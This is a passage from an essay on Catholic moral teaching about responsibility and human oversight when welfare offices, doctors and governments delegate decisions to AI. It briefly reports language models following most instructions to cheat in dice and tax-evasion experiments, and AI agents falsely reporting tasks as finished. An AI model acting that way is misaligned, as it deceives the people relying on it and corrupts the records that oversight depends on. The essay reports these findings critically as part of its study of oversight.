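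Several people can each owe that reply in full. According to Baum and colleagues, the provider of a system and its user may each be answerable for the whole harm. *AI and Responsibility* goes further and describes an "abundance" of responsibility instead of a gap, in which many people are responsible and the difficulty is dealing with them all. An abundance may look much like a gap to the claimant if the director refers her to the vendor, who refers her to the developer. Somebody has to answer her first, and then get the rest of the explanation from the others.

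### Why it matters who answers

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) object that the idea of taking responsibility doesn't fully explain why it matters who bears responsibility. They begin by doubting that people usually know and control what they do as well as traditional theories require. Psychologists have reported that hunger, tiredness and unnoticed cues influence people's choices, and that people often make up reasons afterwards. Some of these findings are disputed, but if even some hold up, a lack of knowledge and control is not unique to AI.

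Vallor and Vierkant think people are still right to demand reasons from one another, because someone who has to face a person they harmed tends to become more careful. This works only if the one who answers is vulnerable to the other's reproach or distress. Software isn't, and neither are many of the people who build and run it, since they never meet anyone it affects. On this view, they owe it to anyone the software harms to be reachable and to let what that person tells them change how they work.

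An office could test this practical justification for the duty by comparing directors who meet wrongly flagged claimants with directors who don't. If those who meet claimants run their systems no better, the justification fails. But good effects can't be the whole justification, because dismissing an innocent caseworker might also make the others more careful, and it would still be unjust to her.

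### Care and restitution in Catholic teaching

Paragraph 47's wider sense of responsibility, as care for others, fits these accounts well. It would lead a director to ask whether the claimant had fallen behind with her rent, but it doesn't determine what the claimant can demand as a right.

Older Catholic moral theology treats this more exactly under restitution, the duty to return what belongs to another or to make good an unjust loss. The manuals that seminaries once used distinguish theological fault, which is sin, from juridical fault, which is a lack of the care that the law requires. A man can commit a juridical fault without sinning, such as through an honest lapse of attention. The usual teaching was that he was then bound in conscience to pay for the damage only if he had agreed to do so or a court had justly ordered it.

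In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas holds that merely possessing someone else's property creates a separate duty to return it. A man who buys a stolen horse in good faith has not sinned, but he must give it back.

These rules treat the claimant's unpaid benefit and her late-rent fee differently. If the law entitled her to the benefit, the office is holding her money and must pay the arrears even if everybody there is innocent. But the office never had the money her landlord charged for late rent. If nobody sinned, she can claim that fee as restitution only if the law or an agreement gives her a right to it. So the tradition supports a duty to repair harm without moral fault, but it depends on law for part of that duty. This is a good reason for the Church to ask for clear rules from governments as well as good will from officials.

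### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to assigning responsibility in advance is that it produces scapegoats. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that it was closed. The operators also had no direct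 reading of the water level. They inferred from another tank that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made serious errors. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had built a control room where operators couldn't see information they needed. Elish points out that "human error" usually refers to the operator's error and seldom to the designer's.

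Rules can make people answerable in advance for systems they only partly control. US aviation law has for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even as autopilots have taken over more of the flying. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) finds the same pattern, a moral crumple zone, in the documentation for AI agents that write software. A welfare office could do the same to its caseworkers if their contracts said that whoever approves a recommendation is responsible for it.

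Elish also describes a contrasting case from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The blame went to its software instead of the technicians. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already done months of work. This suggests a modest safeguard of immediately naming someone to answer for the harm, but waiting for the facts before blaming anyone.

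### Matching responsibility to power and benefit

A better defence against scapegoating is to require the people who had the power to arrange things differently, and who benefit when the system works, to answer first when it fails. The Vatican comes close to saying this about power in paragraph 55 of the note, where it writes that greater autonomy "heightens each person's responsibility".

In the payroll case, the caseworker can approve or refuse a recommendation, but she can't change the software, and she earns the same whether or not the software saves money. She owes an honest account of what she saw and did. She may well feel agent-regret, and a decent manager would neither mock it nor treat it as an admission of fault. A contract that calls her responsible for every approval changes none of this, because signing gives her no more time or information.

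The director has much more power than the caseworker and gets credit for the savings. The director can reverse the decision, pause the system and order a search for other claimants whose employers changed their payroll software. The director, rather than the caseworker, therefore owes the claimant an explanation and an apology, and must see that the office pays the arrears. Any penalty would still need separate proof that the director was at fault. Otherwise, a minister could shift blame onto the director just as easily as the director could shift it onto the caseworker.

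Those who benefit from a system don't always have power over it. The vendor earns money from every licence, but if the office refused to share its results, the vendor could hardly have spotted the error. In such cases it seems fair that those with power should have to explain and correct the harm, and that benefit should count for more in deciding who pays. Their power must also be real. If the ministry gave the director no money for more staff and no authority to switch the system off, the director is in the same position as the caseworker, and the claimant should be able to put her questions to the minister.

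## Delegating judgment to machines

A welfare office can name someone to answer for its decisions and still let software make them. Catholic teaching on whether it should begins with a distinction Pope Francis drew in his speech to G7 leaders in June 2024.

### Choosing and deciding

In the text the Holy See Press Office released, Francis says a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using fixed criteria or statistics. People can both choose and decide, and deciding "demands a practical evaluation". He connects deciding with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom.

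The fraud system makes a technical choice when it compares a claim's score with the threshold. Deciding how strong a suspicion should be before a family loses its income, or whether someone should phone the claimant first, calls for a practical evaluation, which the system does not make.

The distinction helps explain what is wrong with letting software settle a question. The claim that machines are not moral agents explains only why nobody can blame the software. A coin is not a moral agent either, and people reasonably toss one to see who bats first. But Francis argues that some questions need an evaluation that no machine makes. On this view, the caseworker with her 96 seconds is also choosing between two buttons rather than deciding.

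Pope Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding is clearest for narrow systems. A language model can produce options that nobody listed and arguments about which criteria should count, which looks more like deciding. Francis could reply that the model does not care about the outcome, but that would return the debate to feeling and conscience.

Francis also warns of a future without hope if people lose the ability "to make decisions about themselves and their lives". This is a good reason to give the shift worker a say, but a weaker one to prefer the caseworker to the software, because he doesn't make the decision in either case. The Church needs further arguments to show that officials should not delegate decisions about other people to machines, and its documents contain four.

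### Mercy and the hope of change

Leo XIV's warning against automated decisions without mercy repeats words from paragraph 94 of the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, which says that people should not lose the chance to change and grow because of their past. The pope adds in paragraph 128 of his encyclical that a person's future "is not calculable" because it depends on freedom, grace and relationships.

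At the G7, Francis gave the example of software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence at home. It predicts reoffending from facts such as the type of offence and behaviour in prison, and may also have access to ethnic origin, education and credit rating. An unpaid parking fine from years ago could count against the prisoner. Francis objected that human beings can surprise us and a machine cannot take this into account.

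This claim is too strong as a point about prediction. Software can learn that people commit fewer crimes as they get older, or that prisoners who finish a training course do better. But it predicts how often people with similar records change, and a judge may have reason to think that a particular prisoner has changed even though most of them did not.

Mercy is harder to automate. A legislature can tell a system to ignore old convictions, but that mercy is the legislature's and covers only the cases legislators thought of. A merciful judge sees a reason to depart from the usual result for the person in front of her. However, judges do not extend mercy evenly, and a prisoner who reminds the judge of her own son may get more.

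The argument also does little for the shift worker. He declared all his income and has nothing to be forgiven, so he needs someone to read his file properly.

### Exclusion that looks neutral

His problem better fits Leo XIV's second argument, in paragraph 103, about exclusion that is hard to contest because it looks neutral. If a caseworker tells a claimant that shift workers are all cheats, he can complain about her prejudice. If he gets a letter scoring his claim at 0.83, he has no remark to quote and may not know which fact to dispute. The score also looks fair because the office applied the same formula to everyone.

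Defenders of algorithms can answer that software is in one respect easier to challenge than a person. An auditor can run 10,000 invented claims through the system, change only the working hours, and measure how much irregular shifts raise the score. Nobody can do this with a caseworker, who may not know her own prejudices. But the test requires access to the system, which the claimant lacks, so it helps him only if someone with access runs it on his behalf.

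### Political responsibility

The pope also fears that political responsibility will vanish, and this concern is about who makes policy. Suppose a minister wants to catch more fraud and knows that more honest people will lose their benefits as a result. If the minister proposes this as a rule, the opposition can attack it and voters can punish the government. But if an engineer at the vendor lowers the threshold for flagging fraud, the same people lose their benefits without a debate. The pope therefore asks in paragraph 106 for a political system "that does not abdicate its responsibility".

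Leo XIV (2026), in *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*, raised this concern with specialists in public administration on 28 August. He told them that one of today's serious problems is that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". He added that large economic and technological players control these tools and that the state struggles to regulate them.

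The address is short, and Leo XIV did not say which decisions he meant or what administrators should do in practice. He asked for an ethical framework and repeated the encyclical's defence of adopting AI more slowly. But his remark about regulation makes the political argument more serious. A ministry that cannot make a supplier explain or change its product has lost control of part of its policy, even if the minister is willing to take responsibility for it.

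But software does not have to hide policy. Parliament could debate the threshold, write it into law and publish it, which would make the policy more open than when hundreds of caseworkers each apply a private standard.

### Losing the habit of judging

The fourth argument is that people who delegate to machines can lose abilities of their own. The Vatican warns in its 2025 note that AI can deskill workers (paragraph 67) and erode students' ability to do things for themselves (paragraph 81). In paragraph 140 of the encyclical, Leo XIV says that teaching people to use AI includes teaching them when not to use it. The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026) quotes a message sent on his behalf in July that lists "the loss of human agency in critical areas" among the things that prompted the encyclical.

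There is some evidence for the worry in medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. Working without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something other than the AI may explain the drop. They also measured a visual skill, which is quite different from moral judgment.

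Catholics have traditionally thought that people develop prudence by exercising it, so prudence would probably fade with long disuse. Losing a skill matters little when nobody needs it again, as with long division. But a welfare office still needs caseworkers who can notice when its AI system has gone wrong, and a caseworker who has not investigated a claim for five years is poorly placed to do that.

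### The case for delegation

All four arguments compare machines with a human decision-maker who is attentive, fair and open to persuasion, but many human decision-makers are not. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, reports that Colombian asylum applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Whatever explains the difference, an applicant's future depended heavily on which judge got the case.

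In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied how New York judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail. In a simulation, a statistical model could have cut pre-trial failures, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in failures. It could also have made gains while reducing racial disparities. The researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and judges may have had other legitimate aims. Even so, a defendant jailed because a judge misjudged the risk has little reason to value having had a human make the decision.

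More recent evidence comes from medicine, where Microsoft published a study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 of its Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), introduced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system runs several AI agents as a panel that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the possible diagnoses. Like a doctor, it starts without the whole case and has to work out what to ask next. The researchers also estimated what the tests would cost.

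According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On more ordinary cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

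*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticized an earlier version of the study, partly because its 21 doctors could not consult textbooks or colleagues. In the new study, doctors with references still scored less than half as well as the system, which answers part of that criticism. But the study still did not include the specialists or teams who usually handle such difficult cases in real hospitals. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that a simulation cannot establish whether patients would have done any better. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

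Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on records of real emergency patients. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model matched and often outperformed doctors at several stages between arrival and admission. At triage, it gave the exact diagnosis or a close one in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for doctors. It worked only from text, without seeing the patients or their scans. But *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, attributes much of MAI-DxO's improvement to better underlying models, so these advantages are likely to grow.

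### Can accuracy outweigh a human decision?

The Vatican can accept most of these results. In its 2025 note, it welcomes AI that helps with diagnosis (paragraph 72) but says that decisions about treatment "should never be delegated to AI" (paragraph 74). A diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the patient wants, but whether to accept six months of chemotherapy for a small chance of a cure depends on what matters to the patient. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because MAI-DxO also chose tests, and a real biopsy can hurt or injure someone.

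The hard case is a decision about a person that a machine would make better than a human. If human decisions have a value of their own, preserving them means that some people suffer from additional errors. In the hard diagnostic cases, 47 more patients in every 100 would be misdiagnosed. It would be odd to tell them that this was done for the sake of human dignity, especially as the doctors could have used the machine's diagnosis and still decided on the treatment themselves. Where that arrangement works, the conflict largely disappears.

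Human review sometimes fails, because the human makes the result worse or there are too many cases to review. It then matters who bears the consequences. A patient who prefers a doctor's opinion to a more accurate machine's is mostly risking his own health, and whether to take that risk is up to him. Nobody else should make that choice for him without asking. A welfare claimant's position is different because he cannot choose another office, and his preference affects taxpayers and other claimants.

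Accuracy cannot settle the matter for him either, because an average does not show who the errors affect. Suppose an office has 10,000 honest claimants, of whom 1,000 are shift workers. Its staff wrongly accuse 3% of each group, or 300 people in all. A new system wrongly accuses 10% of the shift workers and 1% of the other claimants, or 190 people in all. The system is more accurate overall, but it raises the number of shift workers falsely accused from 30 to 100.

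Someone has to decide whether 110 fewer false accusations justify treating shift workers worse. This is a decision in Francis's sense, and a more accurate system would not settle it. In a democracy, a legislature or a minister who answers to one should make it after hearing from shift workers. The vendor should not make it, since it profits from the sale, and the director should not make it alone. Leo XIV similarly says in paragraph 108 that communities must contribute to oversight and not just receive decisions made elsewhere. Whoever decides could also reject the trade-off and demand a system that treats both groups equally well.

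### Cheating through a machine

Another danger of delegation, even when the machine is accurate, is that people may delegate a task because they would rather not do it openly themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so anyone who saw a two and reported a six gained four cents. The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. The less exactly people had to say what they wanted, the more they cheated:

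| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| They picked example data to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and they cheated at nearly the same rates. The figure for the dial should be read with care, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

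Further experiments used written instructions, which can go to a person or a language model. In the dice task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the orders to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such orders in the dice task and about 60% in a tax evasion task. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The most effective way to stop the models from cheating was to add an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions.

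Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions spare people the discomfort of seeing themselves as dishonest. That is plausible, though they found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. However, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people behave better in a game where a group has to cooperate to avoid a shared loss. It also cites an older experiment in which people chose human agents who would give the least away on their behalf, so people used delegates to avoid responsibility before AI.

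A participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" could foresee false reports and could easily have avoided them. Under the ordinary Catholic conditions, that participant is morally responsible for them, even though the instruction never mentioned lying. The same applies to a welfare director who gives software a savings target and deliberately avoids asking how it will meet it, which is again affected ignorance. The director also loses a safeguard, because some caseworkers would have refused a plainly dishonest order.

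### Which decisions to keep for humans

The argument from mercy applies to decisions where someone has the discretion to forgive or to trust a person again, such as whether to grant parole, expel a pupil or write off a debt. It is not a reason to have humans calculate pensions. It also matters much less when software grants what a person asked for, since nobody needs mercy to receive a benefit they are due.

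A decision is contestable only if the appeal goes to a person who has the authority to reverse the result and the time to listen. The first decision can often be automatic if a mistake is easy to undo. Wrongly stopping someone's income is not easy to undo, because the rent falls due before the appeal, so a person should hear from the claimant before the payment stops.

Under the political argument, people reserve far fewer decisions for themselves, but each one affects everybody in the system. They decide whether to use the system at all, what it should aim for, and how many false accusations are acceptable. The cheating experiments suggest that people should also decide what means it may use. An official who gives software a target should also have to state in writing what the software may not do to reach it.

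The argument from lost skill requires people to keep making enough decisions to stay good at it, but it does not reserve any particular type of decision for them. The welfare office could give its caseworkers a random sample of claims each week to investigate from scratch, without showing them the system's recommendation. This would keep them in practice and let the director compare their conclusions with the system's. If the sample included enough shift workers, the director would have a fair chance of noticing the pattern that led to one of them losing his benefit.

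## Human oversight and whether it works

Even a caseworker who has kept up her skills can let an error through if she lacks the time to look for it or the power to correct it. The Vatican's demand that humans bear ultimate responsibility depends on her having both. If an office assigns responsibility to someone who can neither judge the system's output nor change it, the assignment mainly determines who gets blamed.

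Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. A welfare office could require a caseworker to approve each of the software's recommendations before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". It could let the software stop benefits by itself while a supervisor watches and can halt it, which they call having a human "on the loop". Or it could let decisions take effect and have an auditor review them later.

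Having a person approve each decision looks safest for the claimant, because someone sees the file before payments stop, but it takes the most labour. A supervisor can follow many more claims but will usually notice only patterns, such as a sudden jump in flagged claims. An auditor may find errors that everyone else missed, but by then the claimant is already behind on rent. Scherz and Green argue that for work calling for judgment, empathy and practical wisdom, the only question is how humans should be in the loop, not whether, and the evidence suggests that how they are involved matters a great deal.

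### Meaningful human control

A person can sit in front of a system without controlling it in any useful sense. "Meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about weapons, requires more than a person's presence. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it two conditions in 2018, tracking and tracing, which Baum and colleagues use in their account of oversight.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. Suppose an image classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. It may be accurate for a while, but it is tracking snow and will label a husky in the snow as a wolf. The fraud system has the same defect, because it would have flagged the shift worker whether or not he had declared his income.

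The caseworker could make up for this, because the condition applies to the people and the software together. But to meet the condition, the result would have to be different if he had declared everything, and in the time she has, she doesn't find out whether he had.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. The caseworker knows that claimants will blame her, but she doesn't know how the software fails. The developer does, but may assume that the caseworker makes the real decisions. If so, neither of them meets the condition, because one person must understand both things. Mao and colleagues similarly say that software engineers should ensure that someone keeps both decisive control and an informed understanding of the results.

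Neither condition requires a human to approve every decision. A director who understood the software's weaknesses, accepted responsibility for them and made sure that it responded to declared income would have more control than the caseworker has now, even without reviewing individual cases. A system under meaningful human control can still be bad. If a director wanted to drive honest claimants away and bought software that did so, the software would be under meaningful human control, and the director would be to blame.

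### Ninety seconds a claim

The earlier figure of 96 seconds assumed an eight-hour day without a break. If the caseworker takes half an hour for lunch, she has 90 seconds for each of her 300 claims. Suppose again that one recommendation in 100 is wrong, or three a day, and that she catches 30% of them. She would miss 2.1 a day, or about 460 in a year of 220 working days. If she caught 90%, she would miss about 66 a year.

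She will also reject some correct recommendations. If she rejects 2% of the 297 correct ones, or about six a day, she will overrule the software about seven times a day and be right in about one of those cases. Her overrides still save nearly 200 honest people a year from losing their income. But a director who looked only at how often she was right would tell her to trust the software more, and she might well conclude the same.

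These rates are invented, but the same problem arises whenever errors are rare. Even a careful reviewer raises many false alarms for each real error she catches, and she learns to stop looking after long runs of correct output.

The Vatican recognizes part of this problem in paragraph 67 of its note, where it objects that AI often makes workers adapt to "the speed and demands of machines". In paragraph 46 it also sensibly warns users against depending too much on AI, but the caseworker can't follow that warning when somebody else sets the pace of the work.

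### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it persists with new AI tools, and its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The task was a version of the radiologists' own job, though a wrong rating on a graded scale doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

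Other experiments find smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice that sometimes came from an AI, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at rates of 3.9% and 9.0% in the two samples. These figures aren't directly comparable with the radiologists', but the order of events may matter. These participants answered before they saw any advice, whereas the caseworker sees the recommendation first. The experiment also covers only cases in which people followed bad advice, and doesn't test whether they notice a problem that the AI failed to mention.

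*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures the bias by how often participants agree with the AI. That measure alone can't distinguish someone who sensibly accepts good advice from someone who isn't thinking.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what affects how carefully reviewers work. They asked 2,784 Americans to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three of ten suggestions were right, whether participants who rejected a suggestion had to correct it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. About a week earlier, the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI.

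People who had to supply corrections made fewer of them and accepted more errors. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitude toward AI was the best predictor of performance, and sceptics caught more errors than admirers did.

Many offices unintentionally make it easier to agree with a recommendation than to reject it. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a written explanation, a busy caseworker may not have time to act on her doubts. An office could require a short reason for either decision, or have her record her own view before she sees the recommendation. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of change would help more than a bonus for accuracy.

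There is also evidence that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave them questions in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that suited their work.

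The radiologists are a serious exception to this pattern, so the safer conclusion is that expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The caseworker's training and real responsibilities should help her, but her quota means that she, much like the Mechanical Turk worker, does best by finishing quickly.

### When people and machines do better together

Human review can work well. In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI scored the cancer risk of each mammogram. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI. Among nearly 106,000 women, screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists (Hernström et al., 2025, *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected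 in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial*).

The AI saved radiologists time on easy images, which they could spend on hard ones. A welfare office could try the same approach, giving clear cases a quick look and doubtful ones an hour. It would have to be careful about who decides which cases are doubtful. If the fraud system decided, the shift worker's case might get only a quick look, because the system assigned it high confidence.

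*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments covering many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

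People who are good at a task presumably also know when to ignore the AI. If so, human review will become harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as AI improves, because more of the reviewer's disagreements with it will be mistakes. Keeping human review would then require another reason, such as a claimant's need for someone who can hear an appeal.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they fail to help and also do harm. People mostly cannot do the checking the policies assume. The promise of a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable, so agencies adopt software they could not otherwise defend. When it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

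Scherz and Brian Patrick Green describe the opposite excuse, in which officials blame "the algorithm" to end complaints. An office with weak oversight can use both excuses, telling the claimant that the computer flagged the claim and the minister that a human approved it.

Ben Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that software belongs in this kind of decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. In his proposal, the public would then have a democratic say in whether to go ahead. This would give some practical force to the Vatican's demand that humans remain responsible, because a ministry could no longer satisfy it by naming a caseworker in its procedures.

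The argument doesn't show that oversight is always ineffective. MASAI provides the kind of evidence Ben Green wants agencies to produce. A fair objection is that such a test applies only to new software, so an agency that can't prove its oversight works could go back to officials who make more mistakes without the software. It would be sensible to test the existing procedure in the same way.

### What Article 14 requires

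The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

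The caseworker's office could formally meet much of this. She has a button for rejecting recommendations, and a short course could teach her about automation bias. But the course wouldn't give her more time for each claim, and Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A court could still decide that oversight at 90 seconds a claim isn't effective, or that "support" includes a manageable workload. That reading seems right, since otherwise "effectively" would add very little.

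Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as welfare and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

### From approval to sampling in Utah

In a Utah pilot, physicians shift from approving an AI system's prescriptions in advance to reviewing them afterwards. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a Nolla Health system that has been able to prescribe acne treatments to new patients since 5 October. It can choose only from a few treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a sample every week.

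Loosening the checks as evidence builds up is reasonable, but early results are weaker evidence than they may seem. If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a system with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of making none in 100. After 500 prescriptions with no serious errors, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

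The weekly sample protects patients in a different way. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, five of them are wrong, and the physician checks 50 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is about 23%. Over ten weeks it rises to about 92%, so the physician will probably discover that something is wrong, but by then most of the patients with a wrong prescription will already have used it.

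Sampling therefore makes someone responsible for the system's general quality, but no physician has judged the individual patient's case. This conflicts with the Vatican's rule against delegating treatment decisions to AI, which makes no exception for minor decisions. A defender of the pilot could say that physicians decided in advance which treatments were safe enough to put on the list. That defence works well for acne creams, because the choices are few and the stakes usually low, but it would be much weaker for chemotherapy.

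### Rules set in advance

AI agents make oversight harder because they take many small steps towards a goal instead of producing one recommendation at a time. Approving each step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Reviewing the overall results may come too late, as when the research leader's agent had already cut off her student. Baum and colleagues therefore argue that people should do much of the oversight before the agent starts.

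The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. The more a machine does by itself, the less anyone can usefully monitor it, so more of the work moves to planning beforehand and learning afterwards. Managers have long delegated to people in this way. But a human assistant absorbs an organisation's values over the years and can explain in conversation why something matters. People have to write much more of this down for an AI agent.

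Baum and colleagues call the written result a "normative agenda". It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it must weigh when no rule applies, and when it must hand a matter back to a human. The welfare director could tell an agent to recover overpayments but never to stop a payment before a caseworker has spoken to the claimant. The director could add that losing a week's income is worse for someone with no savings, and that the agent must stop if it starts flagging one group unusually often. The director would then inspect what the agent did, revise the agenda and repeat the process.

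For this to work, the agent's behaviour must change when the agenda changes. Its records must also be readable, and nobody has time to read a million justifications. Baum and colleagues concede that current agents don't appear to meet their requirements. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, which is especially damaging because inspection relies on accurate records. They conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses until agents can meet the requirements.

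Under the Catholic conditions for imputability, a person can in principle be responsible for harm caused through a rule written months earlier, because writing the rule is a voluntary act and the person who writes it can often foresee the kind of harm it allows. The duty to inspect strengthens the case, because a director who sees the agent cutting off shift workers and leaves the agenda unchanged has been warned, like the owner of the ox. If no reasonable agenda would have prevented the harm, the director is answerable for it but not to blame.

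The account fits a research leader with an assistant better than it fits a welfare office. Baum and colleagues limit it to a single person who supervises one or more agents, and say that organisations and shared supervision need further work. In a welfare office, the ministry may write the agenda's purposes, the vendor its default limits and the director the rest, so the problem of many hands could reappear as the agenda is drafted. Baum and colleagues also admit that agendas and inspection records can become "oversight theatre", which is close to Ben Green's complaint about human approval.

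Aquinas held that lawmakers write for what usually happens and cannot provide for every case. The law requires people to return what others have left in their care, but it would be wrong to give a sword back to a man who has gone mad, and somebody has to recognise that exception. Baum and colleagues would have the agent hand unusual cases to a human, but that helps only if the agent detects that they are unusual. The fraud system classified the shift worker's claim as an ordinary case of undeclared income. It would have reached a human only if the director had thought to write a rule about irregular pay.

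## Decisions to kill in war

The Vatican is more absolute about weapons than about any other use of AI. Nobody can undo a death, whereas a welfare director who forgot to write a rule about irregular pay can still restore the shift worker's benefit.

### What the two documents forbid

In paragraph 100 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. It repeats Pope Francis's call to prohibit their use and quotes his statement that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." The statement makes no exception for accurate machines or for wars of self-defence.

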